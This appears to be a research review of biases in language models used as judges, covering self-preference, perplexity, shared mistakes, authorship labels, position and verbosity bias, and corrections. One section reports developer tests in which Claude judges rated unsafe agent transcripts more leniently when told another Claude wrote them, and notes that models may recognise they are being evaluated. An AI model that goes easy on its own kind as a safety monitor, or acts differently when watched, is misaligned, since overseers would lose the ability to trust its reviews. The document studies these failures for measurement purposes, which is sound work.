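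When asked to identify their own writing, models seem to choose the text they think is better. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested 13 to 21 models in several formats and found that models' tendency to claim the better-looking text as their own was a "dominant confound". *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Davidson et al. that found no consistent self-recognition, because models chose the answer they considered best. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), even telling models which candidates might have written a text barely improved their ability to identify the author.

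Results on self-recognition differ between models and tasks, however. According to *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), Ackerman et al. found that the chat version of Llama 3 8B recognized its own text across varied tasks, while the base model, without chat training, did poorly. They could also make the chat model claim or deny writing a text by adjusting its internal activity.

Despite these objections, part of the causal claim survives, since a model trained to recognize its own text may come to favor it more. Fine-tuning a model to identify a text's true author teaches it something that judging quality alone would not, and St. Amand and colleagues found that such training can also increase a model's preference for its own answers on AlpacaEval. The model may only have learned to pick out texts with certain features, however, and then carried this habit over to other questions. This also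 does not show that judges without such training favor their answers because they recognize them. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, even the original bias is in doubt, since it reversed on the same two news collections when Roytburg and colleagues added their control.

In some newer models, the bias is stronger when judges recognize their own answers. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each answer. On programming tasks, when the judges recognized their own code, they were 1.88 times as likely to wrongly pass a failed test in it as in other models' code. When they did not recognize it, they were 0.72 times as likely. Self-recognition could explain this split, but so could a tendency to claim to have written any code the judge rates highly, because such a judge would claim the programs whose bugs it had missed.

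Editing the answers doesn't show whether recognition or familiarity causes self-preference either. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), Mahbub and Feng replaced two words in a judge's answer with synonyms, and judges then recognized their own answers less often. If such an edit also reduces self-preference, the drop in recognition could be the reason. But the synonyms are probably less likely under the judge's model than the original words, so the edit also makes the answer less familiar.

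### Familiarity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. After "Drink plenty of", it might give "water" a probability of 1/2 and "liquids" a probability of 1/50. For a single word, perplexity is 1 divided by its probability, so it is 2 for "water" and 50 for "liquids". For a text of $N$ words (strictly speaking, tokens) with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_N$, it is the geometric mean of these values:

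$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1}\times\frac{1}{p_2}\times\cdots\times\frac{1}{p_N}\right)^{1/N}$$

Two words with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 have a perplexity of $\sqrt{2 \times 8} = 4$, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options.

Models mostly write words to which they assign high probability, so their own text tends to have low perplexity for them. If judges prefer low-perplexity text, they will favor their own answers even when they don't recognize them. They should also favor text by related models, because models with similar training data assign similar probabilities.

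Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether judges favor answers that are less surprising to them, using pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. For six open models, including two versions of Vicuna, they measured the perplexity of both answers (how surprising the text is to the model) and grouped the pairs by the difference. They then compared how often the judge and the human voters chose the first answer in each group. Four of the six judges favored the less surprising answer more strongly than people did.

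The researchers also separated pairs that included the judge's own answer from pairs that did not. For four of the six models, win rates in the two sets were similar at the same difference in perplexity. Authorship therefore seemed to have little effect beyond familiarity, as the explanation predicts.

These were small, early models, and perplexity was not available for GPT-4, which had the largest self-preference in the study. In later tests, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favored low-perplexity answers more than people did. The data included no votes on these models' own answers, so the tests could not compare those answers with others.

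Newer evidence suggests that perplexity only partly explains self-preference. Pombal and colleagues examined the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity for each judge. On programming tasks, judges were still 1.48 times as likely to overlook a failure in their own answers as in those of other models (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61). If perplexity were the whole cause, the ratio should be close to 1, although answers within the same quarter can still differ in perplexity. The ratio was close to 1 on the other two tests, but most of these judges showed little self-preference there anyway.

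Perplexity is also a weak predictor of individual verdicts. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had judges compare answers in different languages. For M-Prometheus-14B, a model built for multilingual judging, the correlation between an answer's relative perplexity and the judge's preference for it was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity alone explains about 9% to 16% of the variation. The judge's language bias remained even when the difference in perplexity was the same. The study didn't test self-preference, but it shows that a bias that looks like a preference for familiar text can have other causes.

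The prediction about related models has better support. Awuni and colleagues found that judges favored answers from their own model family, even though no judge scored its own answers. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write one-sentence captions for 4,500 images and then score all the captions. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and each caption writer's average score, the researchers found that all 12 models favored their own captions. Some related models also favored one another, which Koyama and colleagues attribute to shared components and overlapping training data.

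The medical rankings by Ansari and colleagues suggest how much of the preference extends to a close relative. Their eight judges came in pairs from four companies. An answer ranked 1.22 places higher with its author than with the other seven judges. It also ranked 1.27 places higher with the two judges from the author's family than with the six from other families. Let $s$ be the advantage an answer gets from its author and $f$ the advantage it gets from the author's sibling, both compared with unrelated judges. If the published figures are plain averages over the same rankings, then

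$$\frac{s+f}{2} = 1.27, \qquad s - \frac{f}{7} = 1.22.$$

This gives $s \approx 1.4$ and $f \approx 1.2$, so the sibling model favored the answer almost as much as the model that wrote it did. A judge that favored only text it recognized as its own would do this only if it mistook its sibling's writing for its own.

Family preference doesn't prove that perplexity is the cause. Related models may also share criteria for a good answer, and a model that writes to its own criteria will rate the result highly. In one of Wataoka and colleagues' examples, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4's answer began with a disclaimer that it couldn't see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. Both the human voter and GPT-3.5 preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own. The disclaimer may have had low perplexity for GPT-4, or GPT-4 may have learned to favor answers that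 include one.

The story-element experiment by Chae and colleagues found no self-preference on average, which counts somewhat against both ideas. Each model had recognizable habits. A simple classifier correctly identified which of the ten models had made a selection in 51% of cases, compared with 10% by chance. Judges should therefore have favored selections that matched their own habits. The researchers take this as evidence against familiarity, but the evidence is limited because they didn't measure perplexity, and a typical selection of prewritten sentences may be no less surprising to read than an unusual one.

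### Shared mistakes

A judge may also vote for its own wrong answer because it repeats the mistake. In the earlier multiple-choice example, a model that answered C also votes for C as a judge, whoever wrote it. If the correct answer is A and the researchers replace the C with another model's B, neither option matches the judge's answer, and it may vote for B only half the time, a 50-point drop that looks like self-preference.

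A judge that is confused by a question has no reason to favor its own wrong answer over other wrong answers. But if it makes the same mistake when judging as it did when answering, it will favor its own answer over other wrong ones because it agrees with the conclusion, not because it wrote the answer.

If the explanation is right, harmful self-preference should be concentrated on questions the judge itself answers incorrectly. Chen, Wei and colleagues found this pattern, but it is weak evidence because, when answers are scored against a key, self-preference can only count as harmful on questions the judge got wrong.

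When judging programming tasks, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own programs had failed, but on average only 1.9% of those that unrelated models' programs had failed. One reason could be that strong models make subtler mistakes. Pombal and colleagues report that 65% of GPT-5's failures came from programs that the study's 12 judges assessed with less than 70% accuracy on average, compared with 19% for the small model Gemma 3 4B.

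Subtle bugs can't explain most of the gap, though. Among programs that the judges assessed with 60% to 70% accuracy, GPT-5 was still about 15 times as likely to overlook its own failures as those of unrelated models. The gap also remained on tests that GPT-5 and another strong model had both failed:

| Compared with | GPT-5's relative risk of passing its own failures, all failed tests | Same, only tests that both models failed |
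|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 19.1 | 12.3 |

A repeated mistake would explain this well. If GPT-5 misread a task when it wrote the program, it may misread the task the same way when it judges the program, which then looks correct. Another model can fail the same test because of a different bug that GPT-5 easily finds. But the data don't show whether the bugs were the same, so GPT-5 may also have favored its own code for its style.

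To test whether shared mistakes explain this preference, Roytburg and colleagues compared a judge's wrong answers with other models' answers that made the same mistakes. If shared mistakes were the only cause, the judge should have favored both equally. Averaged over math, coding and general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B still favored its own answers by 7.9 points and Llama 3.3 70B by 13.5. Either the wording or reasoning of the judge's own answers also contributed, or the mistakes were imperfectly matched. Two models can reach the same wrong number by different reasoning, and a judge may accept only the reasoning that matches its own.

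Shared mistakes can affect open-ended answers too. Koyama and colleagues show a caption in which Gemini 2.5 Pro described something that was not in the image. Gemini gave the caption a high score, but the other judges did not. A model that misreads an image when writing may misread it the same way when judging. Similarly, a judge may rank its own answer first among the medical answers because it agrees with the treatment.

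### Stated authorship

Chae and colleagues (August 2026) also tested what happens when judges are told who made a selection. They paired each judge's selections with selections by other models that the judge had scored almost the same without labels. Each judge then scored every selection separately, once labeled "your own selection" and once labeled "another language model", so half of the labels were false. With ten judges, 40 pairs per judge and three repetitions, the experiment produced 4,800 evaluations.

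These are the average scores on the seven-point scale:

| Who made the selection | Labeled as the judge's own | Labeled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label shifted scores by about 0.43 points. The true author made almost no difference, partly because the researchers had matched the selections for quality using the judge's own unlabeled scores. The experiment therefore can't show whether a judge would favor its own work without a label.

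All ten judges gave higher scores with the "own" label than with the "other" label. Compared with their unlabeled scores, six judges gave higher scores with the "own" label and lower scores with the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reliably showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 only the decrease. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores with either label, but more with the "other" label. Since the selections were identical under both labels, neither quality nor familiarity can explain the difference.

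The effect was smaller and more mixed in a repeat of the test with research proposals. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 and novelty scores by 0.24 but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. Judges may associate their own work with certain strengths and weaknesses, since they apparently don't just add points to anything labeled as theirs.

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found that models strongly associated their own names with positive words. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 a list of positive words, such as "love", and negative words, such as "hate". For each word, the model had to choose between its own name and a competitor's. On the public websites, the models favored themselves 87% to 98% of the time.

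This preference disappeared when the researchers accessed GPT-4o through its API, the interface that programs use. GPT-4o favored its own name only 51% of the time against Claude and 53% against Gemini, which is no better than chance. On the website, hidden instructions apparently identify the model as ChatGPT. Without them, GPT-4o may be unable to identify itself correctly, and in one test it identified itself as Claude 2.0.

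Adding one line that told GPT-4o its real identity restored the preference, to 91% and 94%. Telling it that it was Claude or Gemini reversed the preference, so that it favored its real name less than 1% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash also responded to a false identity, though less consistently. It favored its real name over Claude's only 12% of the time when told that it was Claude, but had no clear preference between its real name and GPT's when told that it was GPT.

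The preference followed the identity the models were given. Lehr and colleagues found similar effects when models assessed job candidates, security software proposals and medical chatbots with some connection to the assigned identity. But the main experiment made models choose between names, with no neutral option, which is very different from comparing two answers. It shows that a stated identity can influence a model, but it can't explain why a judge favors its own anonymous text.

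Real model names can have a different effect from the words "your own". Ansari and colleagues repeated their medical rankings on 200 questions with each answer under the name of the model that wrote it. The average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, possibly because the judges could not identify their own names. GPT-4o, for example, could not do so through the API. A model's reputation may also affect its scores. Chae and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Saraf et al. in which the label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them, so Gemini appeared to be biased against itself.

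Labels therefore cause a separate bias. It matters when the setup identifies the work under review as the model's own, such as when a model has to improve its own draft. This bias can't affect judgments of anonymous answers, yet the medical judges were at least as biased without names as with them.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

None of these studies varies the author, the mistake, the perplexity and the label independently. An experiment could do so by starting with questions that the judge answered incorrectly. For each question, the judge would compare the same correct answer with four different wrong ones:

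| Wrong answer | Author | Mistake | Perplexity for the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The judge | The judge's own | Low |
| Match | Another model | Same as the original | Same as the original |
| Unfamiliar | Another model | Same as the original | High |
| Different mistake | Another model | Different | Same as the original |

The gap between "match" and "unfamiliar" would measure the effect of familiarity, and the gap between "match" and "different mistake" would measure the effect of a shared mistake. Any preference for the original over the match could be due to self-recognition. For example, if the judge voted for the original 70% of the time, "match" 65%, "unfamiliar" 55% and "different mistake" 45%, the effects would be 10 points for familiarity, 20 for the shared mistake and at most 5 for self-recognition. Repeating the comparisons with true and false authorship labels would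 measure the effect of stated authorship.

The remaining 5 points would not prove that the judge recognized its own answer, because the original could differ from the match in another way, such as layout. Recognition would be more plausible if the gap appeared mainly on answers that the judge correctly identified as its own in a separate prompt. Since both answers would be wrong in the same way, the judge would be less able to identify its own by choosing the better one. Researchers would need models whose word probabilities they can measure, and they would have to sample many answers to find close matches.

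Stated authorship has the clearest causal evidence, because only the authorship label changed, but it can't explain bias when answers are anonymous. For anonymous answers that are either right or wrong, shared mistakes are the best-supported cause of a real preference, though they don't seem to explain all of it. For open-ended answers, familiarity or shared taste fits the evidence best, mainly because the preference extends to related models. Self-recognition has the weakest support as a cause of bias in ordinary judges, even though training can strengthen self-recognition and bias together.

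## Are more capable models less biased judges?

More capable judges change fewer verdicts when two answers swap places, and they are less likely to favor an answer because it is padded. But they also pick their own answers more often, partly because those answers are better. The evidence is mixed on whether their self-preference also grows when their answers are not better.

"Capable" can mean larger, newer or more accurate, and these don't always go together.

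### Answer order and padding

The July 2026 audit *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared eight judges on the 419 pairs of LLMBar. Four were Qwen 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and the other four were successive releases of MiniMax M2, from M2 to M2.7.

Judges that chose the right answer more often also tended to change fewer verdicts when the answers swapped positions, with a correlation of −0.957 between accuracy and flip rate. The smallest Qwen model changed its verdict on 32.0% of pairs, and the MiniMax models did so on 11.7% to 14.7%. The researchers also measured verbosity bias by padding answers with a fixed, harmless piece of text. The smallest Qwen model scored 0.547 on this measure, and the MiniMax models scored about 0.13.

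This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers only two model families, and the four MiniMax releases were so similar in accuracy that they add little more than a single data point. Part of the correlation is also arithmetic, since a judge that flips on a pair is wrong in one of the two orders. A judge with a 32% flip rate can therefore be right at most 84% of the time. However, the smallest Qwen model was right only 46.3% of the time, no better than guessing, so most of its errors had other causes.

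Newer releases were not less biased. MiniMax M2.7, the latest, had the highest flip rate of the four, although a difference of three points on 419 pairs could be due to chance. Larger models were not always more accurate either. On PandaLM, a set of 894 pairs with human labels, the smallest Qwen model scored 77.9% and the largest 76.9%.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested a wider range of models. They started with pairs of answers in which people had preferred one, then gave the worse answer an irrelevant advantage. To test for verbosity bias, they had a model rewrite the answers so that the worse one was wordier. To test for position bias, they moved the better answer from first place to second. They tested 12 biases in this way, including preferences for confident language and attractive formatting. A judge's sensitivity is the share of its originally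 correct verdicts that became wrong after the change.

| Judge | Accuracy before the change | Sensitivity to length | Sensitivity to position | Sensitivity across 12 biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1% | 66.0% | 52.8% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.8% | 36.2% | 30.0% | 26.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 75.8% | 41.2% | 45.8% | 22.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 80.4% | 13.0% | 25.4% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4% | 22.5% | 7.9% | 11.8% |
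| o4-mini | 83.8% | 30.5% | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 11.2% | 9.6% | 10.2% |

Across these seven judges, higher accuracy went with lower overall sensitivity, with a correlation of about −0.98. The pattern is less consistent for individual biases. Qwen 3 8B was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B but more sensitive to both length and position, and o4-mini was more than twice as sensitive to length as the less accurate Kimi K2.

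The position test also shows that a bias can make a judge look more accurate than it is. The better answer always came first in the original pairs, and Qwen 3 8B chose correctly on 86.4% of them, compared with 79.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the better answer moved to second place, Qwen lost almost half of its correct verdicts and Claude lost about a tenth. A judge that favors the second slot would look unbiased on this test, because moving the better answer there can only help it.

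Zhou and colleagues also compared versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Larger versions were more accurate. They were also noticeably less sensitive to the biases when they judged by writing out a verdict, but versions that worked as reward models had low sensitivity at every size. However, the researchers had first trained all of these models against bias with their own method, which more than halved the sensitivity of the 7-billion-parameter judge. Ordinary Qwen2.5 models might therefore follow a different pattern.

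Judges of the same size and accuracy can still differ widely in sensitivity. Two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B were both right about 83% of the time before the changes, but one had a sensitivity of 11.4% and the other 23.3%. Zhou and colleagues credit the better result to a larger and more carefully selected set of training preferences.

### Strong judges with more position bias

Some strong models showed more position bias than cheaper ones in the 21-judge comparison by Norman and colleagues. GPT-5.4 had an aggregate position bias of 0.083, while GPT-5.4-mini, at less than a third of the price, had 0.013. DeepSeek V3.2 had 0.094, while GPT-OSS-120B (0.037) and GPT-4o-mini (0.047) were less biased at about a quarter of DeepSeek's price. Norman and colleagues had predicted that GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 would both stay below 0.05.

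OpenAI's main models showed more position bias as they became more accurate. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, kappa on JudgeBench rose from 0.309 to 0.487 to 0.606, while aggregate position bias on MT-Bench rose from 0.045 to 0.053 to 0.083.

These exceptions call for caution. Norman and colleagues suppressed the built-in reasoning of GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, so the models may do better in normal use. Ties may also have inflated the figures, as they probably did for Qwen 3 8B. GPT-5.4-mini looks better on this measure than it is, because its flips mostly canceled out.

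Accuracy correlates more strongly with the flip rate than with aggregate bias. Across 11 of the judges, the correlation between accuracy on JudgeBench and the flip rate on the same pairs is about −0.91. Across all 21 judges, the correlation between JudgeBench accuracy and aggregate bias on MT-Bench is only −0.46, and −0.33 without Qwen 3 8B, the most biased judge.

Part of the difference comes from the choice of test set. For the same 11 judges, accuracy on JudgeBench has a correlation of only −0.57 with the flip rate on MT-Bench. A judge that solves a JudgeBench problem can easily tell which answer is better, so the order of the answers has little effect. Many MT-Bench pairs are matters of taste, so the ability to solve hard problems helps less.

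The evidence on length is less consistent. The near-zero length correlations in the 21-judge comparison probably don't measure the bias properly, so they can't show a trend. In *PRIMEAPE*, Llama 3.3 70B favored longer answers more than people did, while the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini did not. Stronger judges may be better at spotting obvious padding, such as the repeated lists that did not sway GPT-4 in 2023, but may still favor longer answers when the extra text is less obviously useless.

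### Self-preference when answers are equally good

Yang and colleagues tried to compare strong and weak judges fairly by using only pairs of equally good answers.

Twenty models answered 100 prompts from AlpacaEval. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote none of the answers, scored each answer from 0 to 10, in steps of 0.25, for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The researchers averaged the scores and treated two answers to the same prompt as equal if their averages differed by no more than 0.25 points. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended cleaning a showerhead with a bag of vinegar, and their answers counted as equal because they averaged 9.25 and 9.375.

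Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders, and replied with a single letter. The researchers counted how often each model picked its own answer both times. As a baseline, they had the same model compare pairs of equally good answers by other models, designated one answer in each pair as the target, and counted how often the model picked the target both times. The self-preference score is the first rate minus the second.

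To test competence separately, every model also judged 100 easy pairs in which one answer had scored at least 2.5 points higher. The table shows 11 of the 20 models. The "No consistent winner" column gives the share of pairs, both answers written by other models, for which the judge did not pick the same answer in both orders. This share follows from the baseline, as explained below.

| Judge | Picked its own answer both times | Baseline | Score in points | No consistent winner | Correct on easy pairs |
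|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 | 13% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 | 32% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 | 17% | 81% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 47.6% | 35.2% | +12.4 | 30% | 85% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 | 33% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 | 26% | 82% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 | 99% | 51% |
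| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0% | 8.0% | −6.0 | 84% | 77% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.7% | 10.8% | −10.2 | 78% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 | 46% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 | 16% | 84% |

Eight of the 20 models favored their own answers by a statistically significant amount, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. Yang and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's self-preference score and the average quality of its answers. They call six models "Machiavellian Judges" because these picked the better answer on at least 80% of easy pairs but favored themselves by more than eight points. In their introduction, they make the stronger claim that greater capability often comes with more self-preference.

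### Were the answers really equally good?

The scores are far too imprecise for a 0.25-point limit. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by an average of 0.54 points when scoring the same answer, and were within 0.25 points of each other on only 48.4% of answers. Averaging their scores removes some of this error, but the measured gap between two answers could still easily be off by 0.5 points. Yang and colleagues reached the same main conclusions when they repeated the analysis with limits from 0 to 0.75 points. This is only mildly reassuring, because a stricter limit doesn't make the scores more precise.

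Errors like these can make strong models look biased in their own favor. Suppose a strong model usually scores 9 and a weak one 8, but both score 8.5 on one question. Because the scores are noisy, the strong model's answer was probably somewhat better than its score and the weak model's somewhat worse. A fair judge would therefore tend to prefer the strong model's answer in these "equal" pairs. Strong models would then seem to favor themselves and weak ones to favor others, as the introduction describes. This can't explain all the results, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote high-quality answers and still had the most negative score.

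Three experts also sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of equal quality. Their grouping agreed with the automatic labels on 79.8% of pairs, so if the experts were right, the labels were wrong on about one pair in five. This was a hard test because the researchers had chosen answers with very close scores. But the figure is raw agreement, which includes some agreement by chance.

The baseline also can't remove general preferences, such as a liking for long answers, though Yang and colleagues designed it to do so. If a judge picks answer X over answer Y in both orders, the pair counts as a win when X is the target and as a loss when Y is. Every pair with a consistent winner therefore counts as a win half the time, whatever made the judge prefer that answer. Apart from sampling error, the baseline is half the share of consistent verdicts, which is why the table can show the share that were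 not consistent.

A judge that always picks the longer answer and always writes the longest answer itself will pick its own answer every time. With a baseline of 50%, it gets a self-preference score of +50 points, even though authorship has no effect on its choices. A judge with the same preference for length that writes short answers gets −50. To rule out this explanation for a self-preference score, researchers would need to check whether other judges favor the same answers, as Ansari and colleagues did with medical questions.

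### Why weak judges can look fair

A model's score also can't fall further below zero than its baseline, because the model can't pick its own answer less than 0% of the time. Llama 3.2 3B had a baseline of 0.7%, which means it reversed itself on nearly every pair. Its score of −0.1 is therefore almost no evidence of how it treats its own answers.

Llama 3.1 8B scored −6.0, and its lowest possible score was −8.0. If it was as consistent when judging its own answers as when judging those of other models, it gave a consistent verdict on 16% of pairs and picked its own answer in 2% of pairs, or one in eight of its consistent verdicts. The same calculation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives about one in four. By this measure, the small Llama model was more biased against its own answers than Claude was, although its published score is much closer to zero.

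The 13 models that were right on at least 80% of easy pairs had an average score of +2.8 points, and the other seven averaged −0.5, so neither group had much of a bias in one direction. Ignoring the sign, the averages were 13.5 and 8.4 points, respectively. The more competent judges therefore seem to have larger biases, but five of the seven weaker judges had baselines below 11%, which kept their scores from falling far below zero. Differences in consistency could also account for much of the gap.

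Some of the low results on easy pairs are also suspicious. Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5-Air are strong models, yet they were right only 51% to 55% of the time when one answer was clearly better. The prompt may have caused the problem for the first two, which normally reason at length but were told to answer with a single letter. They gave no consistent winner on almost 80% of pairs. GLM-4.5-Air's result is harder to explain, because it was consistent on 83% of close pairs and so should have had no trouble with easy ones.

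Yang and colleagues also suggest that reasoning may strengthen self-preference. Their main example is Qwen3-235B Thinking, which scores +33.6, +46.6 and +54.0 points on three types of task that make up 86% of the prompts, but only +12.4 overall. No plausible result on the remaining prompts could bring the average down that far, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

The study gives good reason not to assume that a capable model judges its own work neutrally, but its evidence that capability increases self-preference is much weaker.

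### Tests by model developers

Anthropic uses Claude models to review how other Claude models behave, so a judge that is lenient toward them could hide safety problems. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a test for this leniency. A small Claude model that was not being tested produced transcripts of an AI agent at work. In some of them, the agent did something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. The judge scored each transcript for safety on a ten-point scale, using a prompt that attributed it to either Claude or another company's leading model. The difference between the judge's scores under the two attributions measures favoritism.

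Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was measurably more lenient with transcripts labeled as Claude's, especially when the prompt reminded it that it was Claude. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favored them by less than 0.2 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was in between and noticeably favored them in three of four versions of the test. An early version of Mythos Preview, which was more capable than any of these models, showed a difference of less than 0.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

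A later model, Claude Opus 4.7, broke the apparent pattern in these results of favoritism declining with capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model, reports that Opus 4.7 rated transcripts more favorably when told that another Claude had produced them. Chae and colleagues found the same tendency in Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 again showed no significant favoritism. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists no self-preference test in its table of contents.

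This test measures only how the stated author affects a judge's scores. Anthropic used transcripts from a model that wasn't under test so that judges could not recognize their own work. A model that passes could still prefer its own anonymous answers, as Claude Opus 5 did in the medical rankings by Ansari and colleagues. Capable models may also notice that they are being tested for favoritism and score the transcripts equally for that reason. In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports significant rates of awareness of being evaluated, which the model doesn't always mention.

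### Self-preference on real work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

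This is harmful self-preference by the definition used here, with Epoch AI's own assessment as the reference label. The problem persists in some of the strongest models of late 2026. The cause is less clear. A model may be unable to see the weaknesses that made its work worse, or it may prefer text by any language model to text by people. Replacing its output with equally flawed work by another model would help to distinguish these explanations from a preference for its own work. The comparison covered only recent models, so it can't show whether the preference has grown or shrunk.

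### Is this inverse scaling?

Inverse scaling means performance on a task gets worse as models become larger or more capable. This would be a serious problem for judges, because more capable models would need more correction.

Most of the evidence suggests that more capable models are less biased by answer order and padding. The best evidence that bias can instead increase with capability is the rise in position bias from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, but it comes from only three models and uses a measure that ties can distort.

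For self-preference, the answer depends on what researchers count. Suppose a weak and a strong judge each compare 100 of their own answers with a rival's:

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Its own answer is better | 30 | 80 |
| It picks its own better answer | 21 | 76 |
| It picks its own worse answer | 35 | 12 |
| Total votes for itself | 56 | 88 |
| Share of its own worse answers that it picks | 50% | 60% |

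Total self-preference rises from 56 votes to 88, but a perfect judge's total would also rise, from 30 to 80. Undeserved wins fall from 35 to 12 because the strong judge gives fewer bad answers. Only the figure in the last row gets worse. Chen, Wei and colleagues found correlations of about 0.8 between ability and self-preference, but they measured total self-preference, so the correlations are not evidence of inverse scaling.

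Even the last row needs a control for question difficulty. With the control that Roytburg and colleagues used, Llama 3.3 70B still clearly preferred its own mistakes on general-knowledge questions, while Llama 3.1 8B had almost no such preference. This is the clearest sign that undeserved self-preference can grow with model size, but the 70B model didn't show it in math.

A weak judge may also have little bias because it is guessing. It must be able to tell answers apart before it can consistently favor its own. Self-preference could therefore rise as small models become competent and fall again as larger ones get better at finding their own mistakes. Comparing only two sizes of Llama can't show whether self-preference rises and then falls.

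Yang and colleagues' results within model families are also mixed. Gemma 3 27B favored itself slightly less than the 12-billion-parameter version (+15.2 points against +18.1). DeepSeek-V3.2 favored itself far more than the older V3-0324. The larger Llama models had more negative scores than the smaller ones, partly because the smaller ones were too inconsistent to score far below zero.

To show inverse scaling, researchers would need several sizes of the same model, with another model's equally bad answers as a control. The largest models would also have to make enough mistakes to measure, but Qwen2.5-72B already made very few in Roytburg and colleagues' math test, and newer models would probably make fewer. A good test would therefore need harder tasks, such as Epoch AI's, where people still do better than the models.

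## Which corrections reduce these biases, and at what cost?

Judging every pair in both orders cancels most position bias but doubles the number of calls. Corrections for verbosity bias and self-preference are less reliable. Several help only some judges, and in one comparison the method whose verdicts best matched people's also strengthened most judges' preference for padded answers. Adding judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

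### Swapping the answers and averaging

The log-odds model used earlier for position bias illustrates the effect of swapping the answers' order. Suppose answer A is slightly better, with a quality gap of $g = 0.3$, and the judge has a position term of $b = 0.8$. A wins with probability 0.75 when it comes first (log-odds of 1.1) and 0.38 when it comes second (log-odds of −0.5). Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.56, close to the 0.57 that an unbiased judge would give.

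Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities recovers the gap exactly, since (1.1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.3. The choice between them matters when the position term is large, as it was for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had a term of about −4.7 on the news summaries in BayesJudge. With the same gap of 0.3, its two probabilities would be 0.01 and 0.99, with a mean of 0.503. The mean is not biased toward either slot, but it contains almost no information about which answer is better.

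Many judges return only a verdict, without probabilities. The usual rule, which Zheng and colleagues used in 2023, is to keep a winner if both orders agree and record a tie if they don't. If the judge in the example always returns its more probable verdict, it chooses A in one order and B in the other, so the pair becomes a tie. The same happens to every pair with a gap smaller than 0.8.

A judge whose verdicts vary randomly loses less. If it chooses each answer with the probabilities above, it picks A in both orders 28% of the time and B in both orders 16% of the time, and its two verdicts conflict in the remaining 56%. Among the consistent verdicts, A wins 65%. The position term cancels when the log-odds from the two orders are added, so it doesn't affect that figure. Keeping only the consistent verdicts therefore removes position bias but discards more than half the data.

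Randomizing the order of the answers requires no extra judge calls. Over many pairs like this one, A would win 56% of the time, the same as with swapping. But single verdicts remain as unreliable as before, and measuring the flip rate still requires judging some pairs in both orders.

Neither method reduces verbosity or self-preference bias. The gap $g$ is the difference in quality as the judge assesses it, so it already includes any extra credit for length or for the judge's own writing.

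### Nine strategies on five judges

Soumik compared nine strategies, counting a plain prompt as one of them. The main results cover the plain prompt and four corrections:

- **Swapping** judges each pair in both orders and turns disagreements into ties.
- **The rubric** asks for scores from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, along with a verdict.
- **Step by step** asks for an analysis before the verdict.
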